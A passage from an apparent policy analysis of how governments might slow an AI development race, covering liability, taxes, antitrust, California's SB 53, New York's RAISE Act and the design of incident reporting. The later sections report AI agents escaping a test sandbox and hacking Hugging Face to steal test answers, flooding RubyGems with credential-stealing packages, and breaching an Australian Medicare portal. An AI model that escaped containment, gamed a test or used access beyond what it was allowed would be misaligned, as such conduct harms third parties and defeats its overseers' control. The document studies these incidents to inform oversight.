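The most common objection is that a country that slows its own developers will let foreign rivals overtake them. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a law delayed each new generation of American models by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations and a twelve-month lead after four to six. This estimate is pessimistic because developers could continue research with older models during each wait.

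Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and wants tighter export controls on chips to preserve it. Chip controls could slow Chinese developers without their consent, but they could also make China less willing to agree to limits. Amodei also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If so, the companies behind the leaders would also slow down if the leaders did, though probably by less.

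Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national rules could lead governments to compete for them by weakening regulation. A government can reduce this risk by applying its rules to every company that sells in its market, as the European Union does.

### Who would set the pace?

Another objection is that companies calling for a slowdown may be protecting themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial races are dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning this one when Amodei asked others to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Hashim judged the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress to be weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which gives this concern some support.

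The type of limit determines how much the leading developer benefits. A 90-day wait delays every company equally, so a developer that is three months ahead stays three months ahead. A capability limit disadvantages the leader more, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. Amodei's plan includes both. Independent officials should set the length of a wait and the level of any limit, since each company will prefer the numbers that suit its position.

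### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note that competition often helps the public, for example by lowering prices, and that antitrust law exists to prevent collusion that harms consumers. They argue that companies can agree on a minimum investment in safety and still compete in research. Limits on capability go further, because they restrict the research itself.

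American courts have rejected safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on its members competing on price. The society had argued that cheap work would endanger the public. Competition authorities also have good reason to distrust agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

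In Pachocki's version of the common limits, as Kaplan describes it, companies could each adopt them individually, without a formal agreement. That may not be enough to avoid antitrust liability, because courts can infer an agreement if competitors discuss their plans and then act alike. In a race, rules therefore have another advantage over voluntary commitments, since companies that obey the same statute aren't conspiring. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law.

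### What if the delay costs more than it saves?

Slower development also delays benefits. In the September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power.

In the running example, this objection affects the claim that 7.2 weeks of testing is ideal. That figure assumes that each week of delay costs society $10 million and that rivals take over the lost business. If each week also deprives customers of $10 million in benefits that no other model provides, delay costs society $20 million a week and the ideal falls to 3.2 weeks, the same amount of testing the racing developers do under full liability.

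The objection is therefore stronger for a model that does something new, such as finding a treatment, than for one that closely resembles its competitors. It is weaker when the possible harm is larger or irreversible. If an accident did $20 billion of harm instead of $2 billion, the ideal would be about 16 weeks even at $20 million a week.

### What each instrument would need across borders

A command-and-control rule works abroad if foreign companies need access to the regulator's market. It then covers the models they sell but not those they use only in their own laboratories. To cover those, governments would need inspectors whom both sides trusted. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since its inspectors visit commercial factories around the world under procedures that protect trade secrets.

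Protecting secrets would be harder in AI, because evidence that a company is safe may also help its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw all of it. The United States and China would need an evaluator that both would allow to see such material and whose conclusions both would believe.

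Simple measurements may be easier to share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These would show whether a rival was speeding up without revealing how. A foreign government would still have to check that the numbers were true.

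Liability would need courts that can collect damages from foreign developers. A country could require a local deposit or insurance policy before a developer enters its market, but to offset a race it would also have to set damages above the actual harm. Few countries would let foreign courts impose such damages on their own companies.

A tax would need similar rates in every country, or a charge on imports. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, so that foreign producers don't gain from weaker climate rules. A similar charge on AI services would require estimating each foreign model's risk, which is much harder to measure than a steel mill's emissions.

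A voluntary agreement between countries would need to give them a reason to join and penalise those that break it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Members of an AI agreement could similarly restrict the sale of advanced chips to countries that refused to join or broke their promises. This resembles Han and colleagues' agreements, in which a team benefits from a rival's caution only if it accepts the same limits.

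Preference-shaping doesn't need courts or customs officers. Researchers in different countries read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so a norm can spread without a treaty. But in the race, a developer that gives other people's harm half the weight of its own losses stops testing altogether, so the norm would have to be very strong on both sides. Direct contact may help more where countries race mainly out of fear. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't stop either side from racing, but it could keep one country from mistaking an accident in the other for an attack.

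## What happens when the instruments are combined?

Governments rarely rely on a single instrument. California's SB 53 requires leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which they first adopted voluntarily, and they can be fined for not following them. Combining instruments can make up for the weaknesses of each. But some instruments work against each other, especially when a government wants developers both to avoid accidents and to report them.

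### A law that companies fill in themselves

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers above a revenue threshold to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company recognises dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only in-house. The company decides how to address each subject, so on a literal reading it could comply by writing that it hardly ever uses outside assessors.

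The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry norm, but that not all of them reported enough. The law now requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. Every three months the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Brookings, a think tank, values this continuing contact more than a single check at release.

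The command is narrow. A company must do what its own framework promises, report certain incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53's wording but is stricter in several places. The law firm Wiley Rein lists the main differences in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

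| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| The framework describes | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe one has occurred |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
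| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write further rules |
| Registration | None | A statement every two years naming the company's main owners |

Both states reduced their fines during negotiations. California cut its maximum from $10 million, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

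### What a small fine can and can't do

Suppose the developer in the running example publishes a framework that promises 7.2 weeks of testing. As with a purely voluntary promise, breaking it saves about $58 million, so at a 50% chance of discovery the developer keeps the promise only if exposure would cost it more than $116 million. A $1 million fine lowers that figure to $115 million. If compulsory publication and protected whistleblowers also raise the chance of discovery to 75%, the figure drops to about $76 million. SB 53's disclosure duties therefore strengthen the developer's incentive to keep its promise far more than the fine does.

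Raising the fine alone would create a different problem, because the developer chooses what to promise. Suppose the promise wins it $20 million of goodwill at launch, and ignore any later damage to its reputation. With a $1 million fine, the developer promises 7.2 weeks of testing, does none, and expects to come out $19.5 million ahead. With a $130 million fine, breaking the promise would cost it an expected $65 million, so it promises nothing. It doesn't test in either case, because the tests would cost it a net $58 million, more than the goodwill is worth.

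A larger fine thus leads developers to write more honest but less ambitious frameworks. To get more testing, the state would also have to set minimum requirements for every framework. Neither California nor New York does this.

### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is the most detailed study of SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

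A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues find the verification half underdeveloped. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Two of the study's writers have since joined Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. They know the subject well, but they now work for organisations that the law binds or that carry it out.

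Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Allegations made against OpenAI in 2026 fit this prediction. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged at least three violations in September.

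In a framework published in May, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and assessed them under an older internal framework that doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements.

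Anyone could check this allegation by comparing two public documents, which is what a disclosure law should make possible. The penalty is less impressive, at most $3 million if a court treated each of the three releases as one violation. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, so the Midas Project can publish its analysis but can't take it to court.

The state's own action concerned an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was demanding more information from OpenAI. In November the state sued. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over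 AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

The heading of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. But the older laws also allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, while under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only a fine. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs for weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the allegations are true, getting the company to monitor its tests properly will matter more to the public than making it pay $1 million.

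### A rule for one company can make another careless

SB 53 binds the companies that train frontier models, not the firms that adapt them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show how a duty on the adapting firms alone can make products less safe, although that approach can seem more natural because a medical chatbot poses different risks from a spelling checker.

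The players are a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialised firm that adapts it, for example for hospitals. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the firm or both.
2. The developer and the firm agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings its safety to a level β₀.
4. The firm adapts the model and may raise its safety further, to β₁.
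5. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies divide the money.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue is r × β₁ and the developer's share is δ. Safety work becomes more expensive as a company does more of it, at rates c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the firm. The profits are:

- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

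Suppose r is 2, the companies split revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Each company then earns 1 per unit of final safety and pays the square of the safety it adds.

| Minimum set by the regulator | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Firm must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Firm must reach 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
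| Developer must reach 1, firm must reach 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without regulation, the developer and the firm each add 0.5 to the product's safety, for a total of 1, because adding more would cost each of them more than it would earn. Suppose a rule requires the firm to bring the product to at least 0.9. Because the firm must now meet that minimum anyway, the developer stops its own safety work to save the cost and still collects half the revenue. The firm does all the work and stops at the minimum, so safety falls from 1 to 0.9. Any minimum between 0.75 and 1 lowers safety in this way.

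A minimum of 1.2 raises safety. The firm would lose money if it had to do all the safety work itself, so the developer does just enough of it to keep the firm in business. The developer takes nearly all the gain.

Each company is better off when both have duties than when there is no regulation. Each bears the full cost of its safety work but receives only half the extra revenue, so both do too little without regulation. If the law requires both to do more, each benefits from the other's work.

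Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings, as long as the developer would do some safety work without regulation and the firm makes a profit. In one numerical example with three specialised firms, a duty on the firms alone lowered safety in two of their three fields.

The main limitation is the assumption that customers pay for safety. The developer in the running example earns nothing from testing, so it does no testing that a rule for other firms could reduce. Such a rule is therefore more likely to backfire for qualities that buyers notice, such as the accuracy of medical advice, than for a hidden ability to help build weapons. New York City's audit law for hiring tools is worth checking for this effect because it puts the duty on employers, and the companies that sell the tools may test less if they expect their customers to handle compliance.

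### When a penalty discourages the report

Regulators know less than developers about how models fail, and incident reports are one of their few ways to learn more. Fines and lawsuits give developers a reason to prevent incidents but also a reason to hide them.

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test environment and damages another company's systems, and nobody outside the developer knows where it came from. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $20 million in fines, compensation and lost business. If the developer keeps quiet, there is a 25% chance that someone traces the agent, in which case it pays the $20 million plus $1 million for not reporting. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of $5.25 million, so the developer doesn't report. To change its decision, the government would have to raise the fine for hiding an incident above $60 million or bring the cost of reporting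 below $5.25 million.

Waiving $15 million of the punishment for developers that report would achieve the second. The developer would then report and pay $5 million. The waiver hardly weakens deterrence, because the developer would have expected to pay only $5.25 million if it stayed silent. If outsiders could trace 90% of incidents, the expected cost of silence would be $18.9 million, and the same waiver would cut the expected cost of an incident by almost three quarters. Protection therefore suits near misses that nobody else would discover, not accidents with visible victims.

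American aviation safety reporting is based on roughly this distinction. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does punish violations, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional one if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

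This arrangement would need some changes for AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report works because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but there are only about five frontier developers, so a report about hundreds of escaped agents would identify the company. Legal protection would have to replace anonymity. Who receives the reports also matters. New York's law requires the office that receives them to consider passing them to the attorney general, who brings the cases for fines.

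A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies a similar problem with risk assessments. A company that must report whatever its assessments find, but can choose how thorough they are, has a reason to make them less thorough.

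### Who had to report the attacks of 2026?

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that these would have required a report about the Hugging Face attack.

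The three states define a reportable incident identically. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophe counts once it has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed more than $1 billion of property, when officials would have little need for a report. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A company may not know whether an incident meets all these conditions until after the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to start. California's definition is narrow partly because the late amendments that cut the fine also limited some categories to incidents that had done harm.

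The European duty is broader in one respect and unclear in others. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers defined "serious incident" for finished products before they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack qualifies only if "property" includes computer systems, but the word seems to refer to physical objects.

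The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches. The voluntary Code of Practice also includes them, but neither document binds a court. The Act also mainly applies to models on the European market. OpenAI described the internal model mostly responsible for the attack as not intended for public release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale while the incident was under way, also took part. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office but did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of these packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

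In June an OpenAI agent got into a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". LawAI notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the breach in Europe. Even a report to California officials might not have reached Australia, because the state's SB 53 lets them share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or victims.

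Most of what the public knows about misbehavior by OpenAI's agents comes from the company. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. This is more than any American law seems to have required, though it came months after many of the incidents. Duball (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that official investigations intensified as the disclosures grew. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The California lawsuit is weak evidence of this, because Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part. But other developers may still conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents.

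The federal government has also demanded reports without yet creating a legal duty to provide them. In October the leaders of President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force will build an early-warning system for breaches and hacks, but discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Punishing delay discourages silence, but punishing "inadequate" corrections also discourages reporting, because a company can't know in advance what officials will consider adequate. The message may therefore have little effect until the task force says what a company that reports promptly can expect.

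Europe goes a little further in that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That removes one reason not to report, but the company could still be fined for what the report reveals. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, or protect them from sanctions, as aviation does.

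LawAI wants California law to name events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Companies would have to report these events whether or not harm followed, and maintain reasonable means of detecting them. The Office of Emergency Services could demand records and testimony, and warn other developers about the same weakness. These proposals work well together because the duty to monitor removes the reward for not looking, and the power to investigate makes hiding an incident riskier by raising the chance of discovery. An executive order already directs state officials to recommend a new definition that covers cases like the Hugging Face attack.

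### What should come first?

Instruments reinforce each other when one produces information that another needs. Published frameworks allowed the Midas Project to check OpenAI's conduct against them, and compulsory tests can show a developer the harm it would be liable for. Instruments conflict when one discourages developers from producing or sharing that information, as heavy penalties do with incident reports.

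The order in which a government introduces the instruments matters. Letting a norm develop first worked well for safety frameworks, because lawmakers could copy what companies had already worked out. But a much later law would have left the least careful companies free to publish nothing.

Protection for developers that report incidents should come before heavy fines. While outsiders can trace only a quarter of incidents, as in the example above, waiving penalties for reported incidents weakens deterrence only slightly and gives the regulator information it can't get any other way. Better monitoring and inspection would then make discovery more likely, and the government could limit the waiver to less serious cases. If the government started with heavy fines, officials would receive few reports and have little idea what to look for.

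Companies may come to see a small fine as the price of breaking a safety framework, just as the Haifa parents may have seen theirs as the price of being late. Raising the fine later might then not restore companies' sense that they have a duty to follow the framework.

Developers' duties should start no later than those of the firms that adapt their models. If a weak rule for the adapting firms takes effect two years before the developers' duties do, developers can leave safety work to their customers in the meantime.

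Lawmakers can also make later steps easier. New York's office can require further information after an incident without a new statute, while only the legislature can change California's definition of an incident. Both states let officials accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. A future federal duty could then replace the state ones without a gap, and companies wouldn't have to file different reports about an incident they were still trying to contain.
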